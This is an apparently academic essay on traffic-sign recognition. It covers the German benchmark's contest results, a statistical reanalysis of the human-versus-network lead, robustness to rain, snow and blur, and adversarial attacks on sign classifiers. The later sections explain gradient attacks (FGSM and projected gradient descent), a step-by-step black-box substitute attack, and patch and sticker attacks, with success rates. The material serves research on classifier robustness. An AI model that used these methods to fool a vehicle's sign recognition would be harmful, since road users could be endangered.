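The organisers ranked the entries by correct classification rate, the share of test images labelled correctly. All errors count equally, so mistaking a 70 limit for an 80 lowers the score as much as mistaking a stop sign for a priority-road sign. The right-hand column below converts the published rates into errors among the 12,630 images.

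| Entry | Correct classification rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| IDSIA committee of networks | 99.46% | 68 |
| Best person | 99.22% | about 99 |
| Average person | 98.84% | about 147 |
| Sermanet and LeCun's multi-scale network | 98.31% | about 213 |
| CAOR's random forest | 96.14% | about 488 |
| Linear discriminant analysis, best version | 95.68% | about 546 |

Only the committee beat the people in the final. The multi-scale network had finished narrowly ahead of them in the online stage, but in the final it made almost 50% more errors than the average person.

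The claim that people made twice as many errors as the committee is true of the average person, who made about 2.2 times as many, but not of the best person, who made only about 1.5 times as many. The best person misclassified about 30 more images than the committee, as many as the test set has of a single sign, though Stallkamp and colleagues found the difference statistically significant.

### Scores since 2011

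The organisers kept the benchmark open after the contest, and GTSRB's list of results for the final test set now has one entry above IDSIA's committee. This network, by Arcos-García, Álvarez-García and Soria-Morillo in Seville, scored 99.71 per cent, or about 37 errors. Its three spatial transformers are layers that learn to shift, rotate and scale their input so that later layers receive the sign in a more standard position. In effect, the network learns to correct the variations that IDSIA added at random during training.

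Some published scores are higher, but many are hard to compare. In *Attention-Guided Lightweight CNN-Transformer Fusion for Real-Time Traffic Sign Recognition in Adverse Environments*, Devgan, Singh and colleagues (2026) report about 99.6 per cent for their model and list 99.84 per cent for a tiny network by another group. Such scores mean little unless the paper states which images the researchers tested on and whether they kept images from the same track from appearing in both the training and test sets.

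In *Optimizing AI-Based Traffic Sign Recognition in Electric Vehicles with GELU-Activated CNNs*, Yildiz, Meng and Swash (2026) report 99.75 per cent, probably the best recent score with a clearly described test. They used the official 12,630 test images only for testing and made about 32 errors. Their program is a single network with four convolutional layers and larger input pictures, of 96 by 96 pixels. By the sizes they give, it has about 11 million weights, less than a third of the committee's total.

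Yildiz and colleagues compared ways of treating a filter's output before it goes to the next layer. Their network multiplies each output $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below $x$, instead of setting negative outputs to zero as is usual. Large positive outputs pass through almost unchanged, large negative ones shrink to nearly zero, and small negative ones still affect the next layer. They describe the improvement over the usual method as small but consistent.

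The score comes from their own paper and does not appear on the organisers' list. To monitor training, they set aside a random fifth of the training images in each class. They do not mention keeping images from the same track together, so their results on that fifth were probably too high, but the official test images remained separate. Their survey of earlier work also gives the Seville network's score as 97.70 per cent instead of 99.71, so it is safer to take record scores from their original sources.

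The best programs cut the number of errors by about half in fifteen years, from the committee's 68 to 32 in 2026. With so few errors left, a handful of difficult signs can decide the ranking, and researchers have built larger collections. The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset has over 100,000 street-level images from around the world, according to *Comparing Performance of Preprocessing Techniques for Traffic Sign Recognition Using a HOG-SVM* (2025). *Diagnostic Benchmark for Traffic Sign Recognition* introduces the TS-1M collection, which has about 1.26 million images in 454 categories. Some of its rare signs appear only a few hundred times, and the collection includes separate test sets for particular difficulties.

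## What the comparison with people shows and leaves out

The committee made 68 errors on the German benchmark, only about 30 fewer than the best person. A lead that small could be partly luck. Even a real lead matters for driving only if the images that produced it resemble what a driver or a car sees when it has to read a sign.

### How much of the lead could be luck

Stallkamp and colleagues checked the lead with McNemar's test, which compares two contestants on the same images. The test ignores every image that both got right or both got wrong. It counts the images that only the person misread, $b$, and those that only the committee misread, $c$. If the two were equally good, each of these images would be as likely to count against one as against the other, and

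$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would usually lie between −2 and 2. They report a p-value of 0.01366, which means that luck alone would give one side or the other a lead this large about once in 73 tests.

Stallkamp and colleagues do not report $b$ and $c$, the numbers of images that only the person or only the committee misread, but the published scores and p-value can be used to estimate them. They fit 89 images that only the person misread, 59 that only the committee misread and 9 that both misread. With these counts, $z$ is 30 divided by the square root of 148, or 2.47, which gives the published p-value. If the person and the committee had erred independently, they would have shared less than one error on average, so a few images were hard for both. But most of the images that one of them misread were read correctly by the other.

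The test assumes that the images are independent, but they show only 421 physical signs, and a sign that is dirty or in glare in one image is usually so in the next. A common correction divides $z^2$ by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of images per sign and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on images of the same sign. Here $z^2$ is 6.08, and it must stay above 3.84 for the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With 30 images per sign, a correlation slightly above 0.02 brings it below 3.84.

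The real correlation is probably higher. A single overexposed priority-road sign caused more than 15 per cent of the committee's errors, which means at least 11 of the 68. The committee misread about half of that sign's images, in which the yellow centre had mostly washed out, while the best person read them all correctly. A version of McNemar's test for clustered data takes the difference in errors on each sign, $d_k$, instead of on each image:

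$$z = \frac{\sum_k d_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}}$$

Assuming that every other disagreement concerned a different sign favors the original test. Even so, the priority-road sign adds $11^2 = 121$ to the sum under the root instead of 11, and the p-value rises from 0.014 to about 0.06. If the committee misread 15 images of the sign, the p-value is about 0.11. The person's errors presumably cluster too, because a speed-limit sign too far away to read in one frame is usually still too far away in the next.

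The committee was still probably slightly ahead of one careful person, but the test set has too few signs to settle it. The overexposed sign reduced the committee's lead, and two or three more like it would have erased the lead. The evidence that the best person outperformed all the other programs is much stronger, because the p-values for those comparisons were below $10^{-10}$ and would stay significant with a design effect of ten.

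### Which signs each got wrong

Stallkamp and colleagues also published scores for six groups of signs. The error counts below follow from those scores and the number of test images in each group.

| Group of signs | Committee | Best person | Committee's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47% | 98.32% | 22 | 70 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93% | 99.87% | 1 | 2 |
| Ends of restrictions | 99.72% | 98.89% | 1 | 4 |
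| Mandatory directions | 99.89% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Dangers | 99.07% | 99.21% | 26 | 22 |
| Unique designs, such as stop and priority road | 99.22% | 100% | 16 | 0 |

The committee's whole lead came from speed-limit signs. On all other signs, it made 46 errors and the person made 28. If speed-limit signs had made up less than about 16 per cent of the test images instead of a third, the person would have come first, assuming the same error rates in each group.

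People made most of their errors on small images, in which the digits blur together. The best person made no mistakes on signs larger than 45 pixels, and the average person made none above 75 pixels. The programs, by contrast, did slightly worse on the largest images than on medium-sized ones. Stallkamp and colleagues suggest that motion blur and double images of nearby signs may be the reason, but warn that the test has few large images, so one badly read sign can pull the score down.

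A sign that a driver can't read at a distance becomes readable as the car approaches. If a sign is 10 pixels wide at 200 metres, as in one of the camera systems described earlier, it reaches 45 pixels at about 44 metres. At 108 km/h, the car is then a second and a half from the sign. That is late for comfortable braking, but still before the speed limit takes effect. Drivers also look at the sign itself, so the resolution of a 2010 camera doesn't limit them. Much of the human error counted in the contest came from difficulty in reading poor camera images.

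Some of the committee's errors would remain at close range. Some came from graffiti or reflections on the sign, and two came from boxes that an annotator had drawn inaccurately, which left the sign off-centre. Stallkamp and colleagues note that people classify these images easily. In a car, a detector draws the boxes and may well be less accurate than an annotator. But the car also has several chances to read each sign. The committee read about half the images of the overexposed sign correctly, so a program that combined the frames might have recovered the right label.

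Stallkamp and colleagues gave all errors equal weight because they considered every sign equally important, however often it appears, but some errors have much worse consequences on the road than others. The person sometimes mistook the general danger sign, an exclamation mark, for the warning of traffic lights, and a driver who makes this mistake will slow down anyway. Reading a 30 limit as 80 is much more serious. A car that overlooks a priority-road sign may give way when it needn't, which could surprise the driver behind. A score designed for driving would weight each kind of confusion by its consequences, and the ranking would then depend on those weights.

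A fair comparison would also have to allow for waiting until a sign is easier to read. The people tested had to choose one of 43 classes for every image, whereas a driver who can't yet read a distant sign looks again. When Cireşan and colleagues discarded the 1 per cent of images on which the committee was least confident, its error rate fell from 0.54 to 0.24 per cent.

### Finding the sign, seeing it twice and going abroad

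Every image in the contest contained a sign that an annotator had already found, so neither the programs nor the people had to find signs themselves. On the road, a program must also tell signs from adverts and shop fronts. Drivers often miss signs, and Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition through Sliding Windows* that distraction is a cause. The people in the contest had nothing else to attend to. A comparison on the road might therefore favour machines more than the contest did, but only if their detectors miss fewer signs than drivers do.

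Because the frames were shuffled, neither people nor programs could use successive views of a sign as the car approached it. Atif and colleagues tested how much extra frames help. Their program runs a classifier on each of the last two or three frames and keeps all the probabilities it produces. A second classifier makes the final choice from these probabilities, so it can learn, for example, which kinds of uncertainty in one frame the next frame usually resolves. On Italian signs, some filmed at night or in fog, the best single-frame classifier scored 96.03 per cent, and adding one or two frames removed every error.

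That result is not conclusive. The Italian test had only 123 sequences, and with so few, a program with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would still get a perfect score about one time in twelve. The researchers had also tried many combinations of classifiers, and only some of the combinations scored perfectly. They sorted signs into nine broad categories by shape, colour and content, so the program probably did not have to tell a 30 from an 80, which is where people had most difficulty in the German contest. It is still plausible that extra frames improve recognition. They help whenever the cause of an error, such as blur or a passing reflection, changes between frames, but they help much less with graffiti, which stays the same.

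The contest covered only German signs, and its training and test images came from the same camera on the same drives. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested networks without this advantage. The 19 networks were trained on the worldwide TS-1M collection, with the German benchmark and all other German images removed, and then tested on the German signs. They scored between 90.1 and 95.0 per cent, so their error rates were roughly ten to twenty times the committee's.

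Part of the gap arises because the networks in this test chose among 454 categories instead of 43, which gave them many more ways to be wrong. But the training data still included similar signs from neighbouring countries such as Belgium and Poland, which made the test easier. Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure for nine other collections. With Polish signs held out, most networks scored between 84 and 89 per cent, but CLIP, a network that had first learned to match pictures with captions, reached 97.2 per cent. CLIP did best on every collection except the German one. How much accuracy a network loses on another country's signs may therefore depend a good deal on what it learned before it was trained on any signs.

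Rare signs, which the German benchmark leaves out, are harder for networks. In the TS-1M tests, accuracy on categories with fewer than 40 test images ranged from 80.9 to 92.9 per cent, compared with 91.6 to 95.3 per cent overall. On crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, it ranged from 83.3 to 93.1 per cent. These figures may be too high, because Zhao and colleagues kept altered copies of an image on the same side of the split between training and test data but don't mention doing so for different images of the same physical sign.

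### Darkness, rain, snow and blur

The camera car recorded the German signs only by day, and *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* lists the benchmark among five sign collections from sunny weather. *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018), an account of a student contest on signs in difficult conditions, describes the usual test sets as too limited to predict how programs perform when conditions are not ideal.

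Even differences in brightness within daylight can cause errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that separated dark and bright images from the ten largest German classes. Classifiers apparently trained on the dark images labelled only about 50 per cent of the bright ones correctly. The experiment treats the dark images as night-time pictures, which they can't be, so it provides little evidence about the effects of headlights and reflective paint. But it suggests that a classifier can depend heavily on being trained with the right range of brightness.

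Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) ran a more controlled test in *CURE-TSR*. They used visual-effects software to add 12 kinds of damage, each at five levels, to video of Belgian streets. They trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 undamaged signs of 14 types and tested them on about 200,000 damaged ones. Severe blur or overexposure lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 27 per cent. Errors in video compression, which shift parts of the picture out of place, lowered accuracy by at least 30 per cent at the mildest level. Darkening lowered it by only a few per cent, because the classifiers first evened out each image's brightness and contrast. The committee in the German contest prepared its images in a similar way, so it would probably have classified dark and bright images more accurately than the classifiers that scored 50 per cent.

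Accuracy fell most where the damage removed or displaced the sign's outlines. Much of the loss from rain came at the first level, since the simulated drops already covered parts of the sign. Temel and colleagues then added damaged images to the training data. Damaged versions of signs already in the training set lowered average accuracy by 0.45 per cent. Damaged signs from a game engine, which brought new angles and lighting, raised most classifiers' accuracy by about two per cent or more. They helped even in haze, although the added images contained none, perhaps because haze resembles a mixture of blur and overexposure.

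The seven classifiers were weak even for 2017, but *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with a similar small network and better training. It used the snow and rain images from the same collection. Mild snow did little harm, but a network trained only on clean images scored 57.9 per cent in the heaviest rain and below 70 per cent in the heaviest snow.

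They also measured whether the network's confidence fell along with its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the $n$ predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

In the heaviest rain, the gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy exceeded 30 percentage points. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was at least 88 per cent, while its accuracy was 58 per cent. Bad weather can therefore cause a network to misread signs with high confidence, so a car can't always rely on low confidence to catch mistakes.

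Training on simulated weather helps somewhat. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used a second network to add realistic snow or rain to clean images of signs, and searched for the weather that most confused the classifier. They then trained the classifier on the resulting images. This raised accuracy at the highest level to about 76 per cent in snow and 70 per cent in rain, and lowered the calibration error in snow to about 20 points. In heavy rain, a classifier trained against small adversarial changes to the pixels scored 54.0 per cent, slightly less than one with ordinary training.

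Blur also seems to change which part of the picture a network relies on. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which introduces a collection of computer-generated German signs, reports a test with three levels of motion blur. The classifier's robustness score fell modestly, from 0.90 to 0.84, but the share of the evidence for its decisions that lay on the sign rather than the background fell from 0.74 to 0.58. A network that relies on the background may do well when the test backgrounds resemble those in training but fail elsewhere.

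All these experiments tested only programs, so they don't show whether people would have done better on the same images. Temel and colleagues note that even people may struggle with signs broken up by compression errors. Drops overlaid on a video also differ from real rain, which wets the windscreen and the road and affects the driver's view as well as the camera's.

### People and networks on the same degraded pictures

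The most careful comparisons of people and networks on damaged images use everyday objects instead of signs. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 responses from people in a laboratory. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise that cut short further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories such as car, dog or bottle. Three well-known networks classified the same kinds of pictures, degraded in 12 ways.

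People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more robust to every other change, slightly at low contrast and much more so with blur, noise or rotation. People's wrong answers were also spread fairly evenly over the categories, whereas the networks' answers became concentrated in a few, and one network labelled almost every image a bottle in strong noise.

The researchers then trained networks directly on degraded pictures. These networks beat people on the exact kind of degradation they were trained on but improved almost not at all on other kinds. A network trained on pictures with scattered black and white dots did no better than guessing when the noise was random greys, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

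The German contest fits this pattern well. The committee had trained on more than 39,000 images with the same camera's blur, glare and low resolution, while most of the people were seeing such images for the first time. Compared with people, the committee did best on tiny images of speed-limit signs, a kind of degradation common in its training data, and worst on a sign so overexposed that its colour had nearly gone, which was presumably rare there. The contest did not vary these conditions separately, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it would account for both the high benchmark scores and the large drops in accuracy in unfamiliar weather.

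Newer networks have narrowed the gap in general robustness. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that older tests have become too easy because networks now train on vast collections of web pictures, which already contain blur, noise and bad weather. They therefore designed six distortions unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 networks and collected 11,400 responses from nineteen people, who had two and a half seconds to look at each picture. The best networks matched or beat the best people.

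So it is no longer safe to assume that people cope better than networks with unfamiliar damage to an image. But this result applies to the best of the large networks, and the average network did much worse. Networks that run on a car's own hardware are usually far smaller, and recognising a bird under a mosaic is a different task from reading a digit through spray. An experiment in which drivers and current networks see the same signs in the same rain, at the same distance and for the same fraction of a second, would be much better evidence about driving than either the German contest or the tests with objects.

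### Whether people can still read an altered sign

The definition of an adversarial change includes the claim that people still read the sign correctly. Researchers who design attacks often support this claim with photographs or with a measure of image similarity. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), for example, alters signs to imitate fading, cracks, rust and dirt, and compares them with photographs of damaged signs to judge how realistic they look. A network converts each picture into a list of features, and a formula measures the distance between the two sets of features. The distance was 25 for the imitation damage and 37 for an older method that only shifts the colours. On a second set of damaged signs, the distances were 72 and 89.

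A lower distance means that the altered signs resemble real damage more closely in the features this network extracts. It doesn't show that a driver would take them for ordinary wear or still read "50" on them. Looking natural and staying readable can also conflict, since heavy rust looks entirely natural but may hide a digit from everyone. The German contest offers a little evidence that people are hard to fool in this way, since they easily read the graffiti-covered signs that the committee misread. But those people could look at an enlarged picture for as long as they liked. To find out how drivers would interpret an altered sign, researchers would have to show it to them for about as long as a glance from a moving car, then ask what they read and whether anything seemed wrong with the sign.

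## Changes made to the digital image

If no pixel changes by more than one or two per cent of the brightness range, people can almost certainly still read the sign, and they would probably see no difference if they compared the altered picture with the original. An attacker who works on the picture file can set every pixel exactly, and changes this faint can be enough to make a recognition program classify a "50" as an "80".

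### How thousands of tiny changes add up

An imaginary classifier, much simpler than a real network, takes in a colour picture of 48 by 48 pixels as 6,912 numbers between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. If the total is above zero, it outputs "50", and otherwise "80". Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.02. For a photograph of a 50 sign, the total is 1.5.

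The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, each by 4/255. Ordinary picture files store brightness in 255 steps, so this is four steps, or 1.6 per cent of the range. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but there are 6,912 of them:

$$6{,}912 \times 0.02 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 2.17$$

The score falls from 1.5 to about −0.67, and the output becomes "80". Three steps would have been enough, since they lower the score by 1.63. Random changes of four steps would typically have moved the score by only about 0.03. (An input that is already 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so on a real photograph the calculated attack would be slightly weaker.)

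This explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). In the paper's notation, changing each of $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. The total shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each input stays the same. With the same average weight, the score for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels would shift by only 0.96, too little to overturn a margin of 1.5. Larger pictures are not necessarily easier to attack, though, because a classifier trained on them may have smaller weights.

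Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a real classifier of this simple kind, which told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of the brightness range. Changes of that size are plainly visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people could still read them easily.

Training on random noise gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deeper network on digits with random changes of the same size as their calculated ones, and it still misread 86.2 per cent of the digits altered by calculation. The same kind of network with ordinary training misread 89.4 per cent.

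### The gradient attack, in one step and in many

In a weighted sum, the sign of each weight shows which way to push that input. A network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker calculates a gradient instead. For every input, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that input rose slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues called their attack the fast gradient sign method:

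$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the altered one and $y$ is the correct label. The network is $f_\theta$, with fixed weights $\theta$, and the loss $J$ is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input. The sign function replaces every positive rate with +1 and every negative one with −1, so each input moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the change instead of adding it.

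The method needs only one gradient calculation per picture. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the output of GoogLeNet, a network that classifies everyday photographs. Their $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary picture file can store.

Kurakin and colleagues extended the method to many small steps in 2016, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The usual form is now projected gradient descent:

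$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(f_\theta(x_k),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The picture after $k$ steps is $x_k$, and $\alpha$ is the size of one step, which is smaller than $\epsilon$. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves any input that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1. The starting point $x_0$ is either the original picture or a random one within the limits. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes the procedure as a search for the allowed picture with the highest loss.

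### What the weighted sum leaves out

The linear explanation was generally accepted by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), but it describes deep networks only roughly. A network that sets negative sums to zero consists of many linear pieces. As long as no sum inside it crosses zero, each of its scores is a weighted sum of the pixels, as in the worked example. When a sum crosses zero, the network switches to another piece with different weights.

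*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an ordinary picture and its attacked version did not lie on the same linear piece of the network's function, and that the network's output was considerably less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. Small effects can still add up in a deep network, but the effective weight of each pixel changes along the way, so the gradient at the original picture does not reliably predict the total shift. Several short steps usually work better than one long one because the attacker recalculates the gradient after each step.

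A sign classifier also has many labels. On the German benchmark, the correct label must score higher than 42 others, and a change that raises one wrong label's score may lower another's. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a weighted sum, can in principle give the same label to every picture close to a training picture. Deep networks therefore need not be fragile, but ordinary training does nothing to rule out fragility.

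A gradient attack can also fail because the attacker ran it badly, for instance by using the wrong step size. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks meant to avoid this. Two of them are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust the step size as they run and carry over part of the previous movement. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all unprotected image classifiers to below 10 per cent, though the paper also cites criticism that the altered pictures are easy to detect. Training against attacks helps but does not restore normal accuracy. With changes of up to 4/255, the size in the worked example, protected networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) labelled about 39 to 54 per cent of everyday photographs correctly, compared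 with about 70 to 79 per cent without an attack.

### A sign classifier attacked through a substitute

All these calculations need the network's weights. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker could attack a network without them. The 2023 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* describes their attack as the first black-box attack on a classifier for the German benchmark.

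They trained a target network on 35,000 of the benchmark's images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker could send this network any picture and see the label it chose, but nothing else. The attack then went as follows:

1. Collect a small set of sign images, either 500 or 1,000, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on those labels.
3. For each image, use the substitute's gradient to find the direction in which its score for that label changes fastest, and add a copy of the image moved a short way in that direction.
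4. Ask the target to label the new images, retrain the substitute on the larger set, and repeat for six rounds.
5. Run the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and send the altered pictures to the target.

The third step concentrates queries where the substitute's output changes most, because those queries are the most useful for learning how the target separates classes. When Papernot and colleagues used images of random noise instead, the substitutes learned nothing useful.

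The substitutes classified only 60 to 71 per cent of signs correctly, but the attack still worked. At the size of change that Papernot and colleagues highlight, the target misclassified between 64.24 and 69.03 per cent of the altered pictures. The least accurate substitute worked at least as well as the others. A substitute's accuracy apparently matters less than how closely its response to small changes resembles the target's. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of substitute and target were correlated, which would explain why a change computed on one often causes the other to misclassify the picture.

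Their $\epsilon$ of 0.3 is measured in standard deviations of the pixel values, not as a fraction of the brightness range. If the standard deviation was about a quarter of the range, the change was around 20 of the 255 brightness steps, about five times as large as in the worked example. They describe the altered images as hard for people to distinguish from the originals, but report no test of this. They also give no accuracy for the target network on unaltered signs, so the experiment does not show whether a network that reads signs as well as people can be this fragile.

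Later black-box attacks have estimated the target's gradient more directly. The 2023 survey describes experiments by Woitschek and colleagues on a public network with spatial transformer layers, which are also used in the Seville network at the top of the organisers' list. One of their methods changes all the pixels at random, first one way and then the opposite way, and compares the target's outputs. Each comparison gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and combining many of them gives a usable one. The drawback is that the attacker has to query the target many times.

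### Attacks on classifiers with human-level accuracy

The average person in the German contest labelled 98.84 per cent of the images correctly, and the best person 99.22 per cent. A network that beat both scores but failed under attack would show that human-level accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

The clearest recent comparison of the two gradient methods on German signs used networks just below this level. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) attacked three convolutional networks on half of the official test set. The best of them, EfficientNetB0, scored 98.16 per cent on the unaltered images. The one-step attack with an $\epsilon$ of 0.03 (about eight brightness levels if their pixel values run from 0 to 1) lowered its accuracy only to 97.32 per cent. Projected gradient descent with the same limit, using ten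 steps of 0.006 from a random start, lowered it to 55.47 per cent.

Even this probably overstates the network's robustness. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on a set of Arabic signs, where EfficientNetB0 scored 92.14 per cent under attack with a limit of 0.03 and 92.21 per cent with a limit of 0.05. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so accuracy under the worst possible changes cannot rise with the limit. The attack had evidently not found those changes. By contrast, *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) reports that both methods cut the accuracy of a classifier of American signs from over 84 per cent to below 10 per cent, though the classifier was far less accurate than people even before the attacks.

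Gao and colleagues also graded every possible confusion between signs by its danger. EfficientNetB0 made about 2,800 errors on the German images under the repeated attack, and 118 of them were in the most serious grade, which includes reading a 60 limit as 120. The attack was untargeted, so each error was whichever wrong label was easiest to reach. An attacker who aimed for high speed limits could presumably cause more serious errors. The grades are also debatable, since they class mistaking a stop sign for "go right" as harmless.

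Recent tests on more accurate networks have mostly used transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers. In every layer, it updates each tile's list with information from the other tiles, using learned weights that depend on what the tiles contain. It can therefore relate opposite corners of a sign in its first layer, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring pixels. In principle, altering one tile can also change the lists for all the others.

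In a 2025 paper, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues tested three vision transformers on the German benchmark. The paper is also called *Seeing isn't Believing* but is unrelated to the 2018 study of detectors mentioned earlier. They enlarged the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and covered a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2 per cent of the area, with a patch. They could change the pixels within the square by any amount. They used one network to generate the patch and another, trained on everyday photographs, to identify the region of the picture that mattered most for the label.

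The transformer ViT-B/16 labelled 99.93 per cent of unaltered signs correctly, and the patch succeeded on 89.54 per cent of pictures. A patch in a random position succeeded on only 1.30 per cent, so covering part of the sign does not by itself explain the patch's success. A larger transformer, ViT-L/14, was 99.32 per cent accurate on unaltered signs, and the patch succeeded on 90.89 per cent.

These figures have some problems. The accuracies are those reported by the networks' publishers, and 99.93 per cent would mean about nine errors on the official test, fewer than any entry on the organisers' list. The paper also defines success in one place as producing the attacker's chosen label and in another as producing any wrong label. Kazoom and colleagues call the attack black-box, but they computed the patch from the attacked network's own output probabilities, so their attacker needed a good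 deal of access to it. Ten people judged whether the patches looked natural, not whether they could read the sign. Even so, the success rates are so high that these problems are unlikely to change the basic result.

An attack computed without any access to the network does less damage. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered German sign images to fool one fixed convolutional network and then ran four others on the same images. Each altered image had a darkened area that imitated a shadow, a patch of bright light, or a pattern computed by Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method. One of the four networks, a transformer called Swin-T, scored 99.48 per cent on unaltered signs, above the best person in the contest. It scored 75.6 per cent with the light, 71.1 per cent with the shadows and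 66.9 per cent with the stickers. MohajerAnsari and colleagues left attacks that use the tested network's own gradients to future work, so these scores are weak evidence of Swin-T's worst-case accuracy.

The table compares the main results with the accuracy of the same networks before the attack.

| Network | Correct before attack | Change to the image | Misread after attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
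| ViT-B/16 | 99.93% | Patch on 2% of the picture | 89.5% | Kazoom and colleagues |
| ViT-L/14 | 99.32% | Patch on 2% of the picture | 90.9% | Kazoom and colleagues |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.81% | Patch on 2% of the picture | 97.1% | Kazoom and colleagues |
| Swin-T | 99.48% | Sticker pattern computed on another network | 33.1% | MohajerAnsari and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.98% | Sticker pattern computed on another network | 41.1% | MohajerAnsari and colleagues |
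| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | Every pixel by up to 0.03, ten steps | 44.5% | Gao and colleagues |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | Every pixel by 0.03, one step | 2.7% | Gao and colleagues |

A classifier can clearly match human accuracy and still be fooled by patches and by imitation shadows, light and stickers. The evidence from German signs is less direct for faint changes to every pixel, because EfficientNetB0 was slightly less accurate than the average person. But AutoAttack fools nearly every unprotected image classifier, and there is no obvious reason why a slightly more accurate sign classifier would be an exception.

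Transformers may be somewhat harder to fool, but they don't appear to be immune. The imitation wear in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* worked almost every time on small convolutional networks and also had high success rates on transformers. In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' tests, the two transformers withstood shadows and stickers better than the two convolutional networks, but they had also been more accurate before the attack.

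Attacks transfer better to some networks than to others. In tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, Swin-T misclassified 33.1 per cent of the images with sticker patterns, while ResNet-18, one of the convolutional networks, misclassified 49.6 per cent with the same patterns. ResNet-18's lower accuracy on unaltered signs (96.01 per cent) explains only a small part of that gap. An attacker who doesn't know which design a car uses therefore cannot assume the highest transfer rate.

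The committee that won the German contest averaged the outputs of 25 networks. An attacker who had all the weights could still compute a gradient for the average, because it is a function of the pixels, though some of the committee's contrast adjustments would complicate the calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues found that averaging several models did not make them much less vulnerable. In Gao and colleagues' test, the best combination of three networks labelled 62.4 per cent of the images correctly under the repeated attack, compared with 56.8 per cent for the best single network.

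### What the attacker needs, and what the error rate means

To use a digital attack on a moving car, an attacker would have to install software that altered each picture between the camera and the classifier. A change computed for one picture is unlikely to fit the next, in which the sign is larger and in a slightly different place. At 30 frames a second, an attack with ten steps would need 300 gradient calculations a second, unless the attacker had prepared a change that worked on many pictures.

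Anybody who can change the digital image inside a car could more easily, for example, replace the picture of a 50 sign with one of an 80 sign or send a false speed limit directly to the dashboard. Gilmer and colleagues' objection to subtle changes therefore applies even more strongly here than to stickers. Papernot and colleagues accepted that attacking a car would require changing the physical sign so that it produced the intended picture inside the car, and they thought stickers or paint might do this.

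To build a substitute, an attacker also needs to get labels from the target system for many images. If every round doubled the collection, as in Papernot and colleagues' basic procedure, 1,000 starting images would have grown to 64,000 labelled ones. An attacker who held each picture in front of a car's camera and read the label off the dashboard would need about 89 hours at five seconds a picture.

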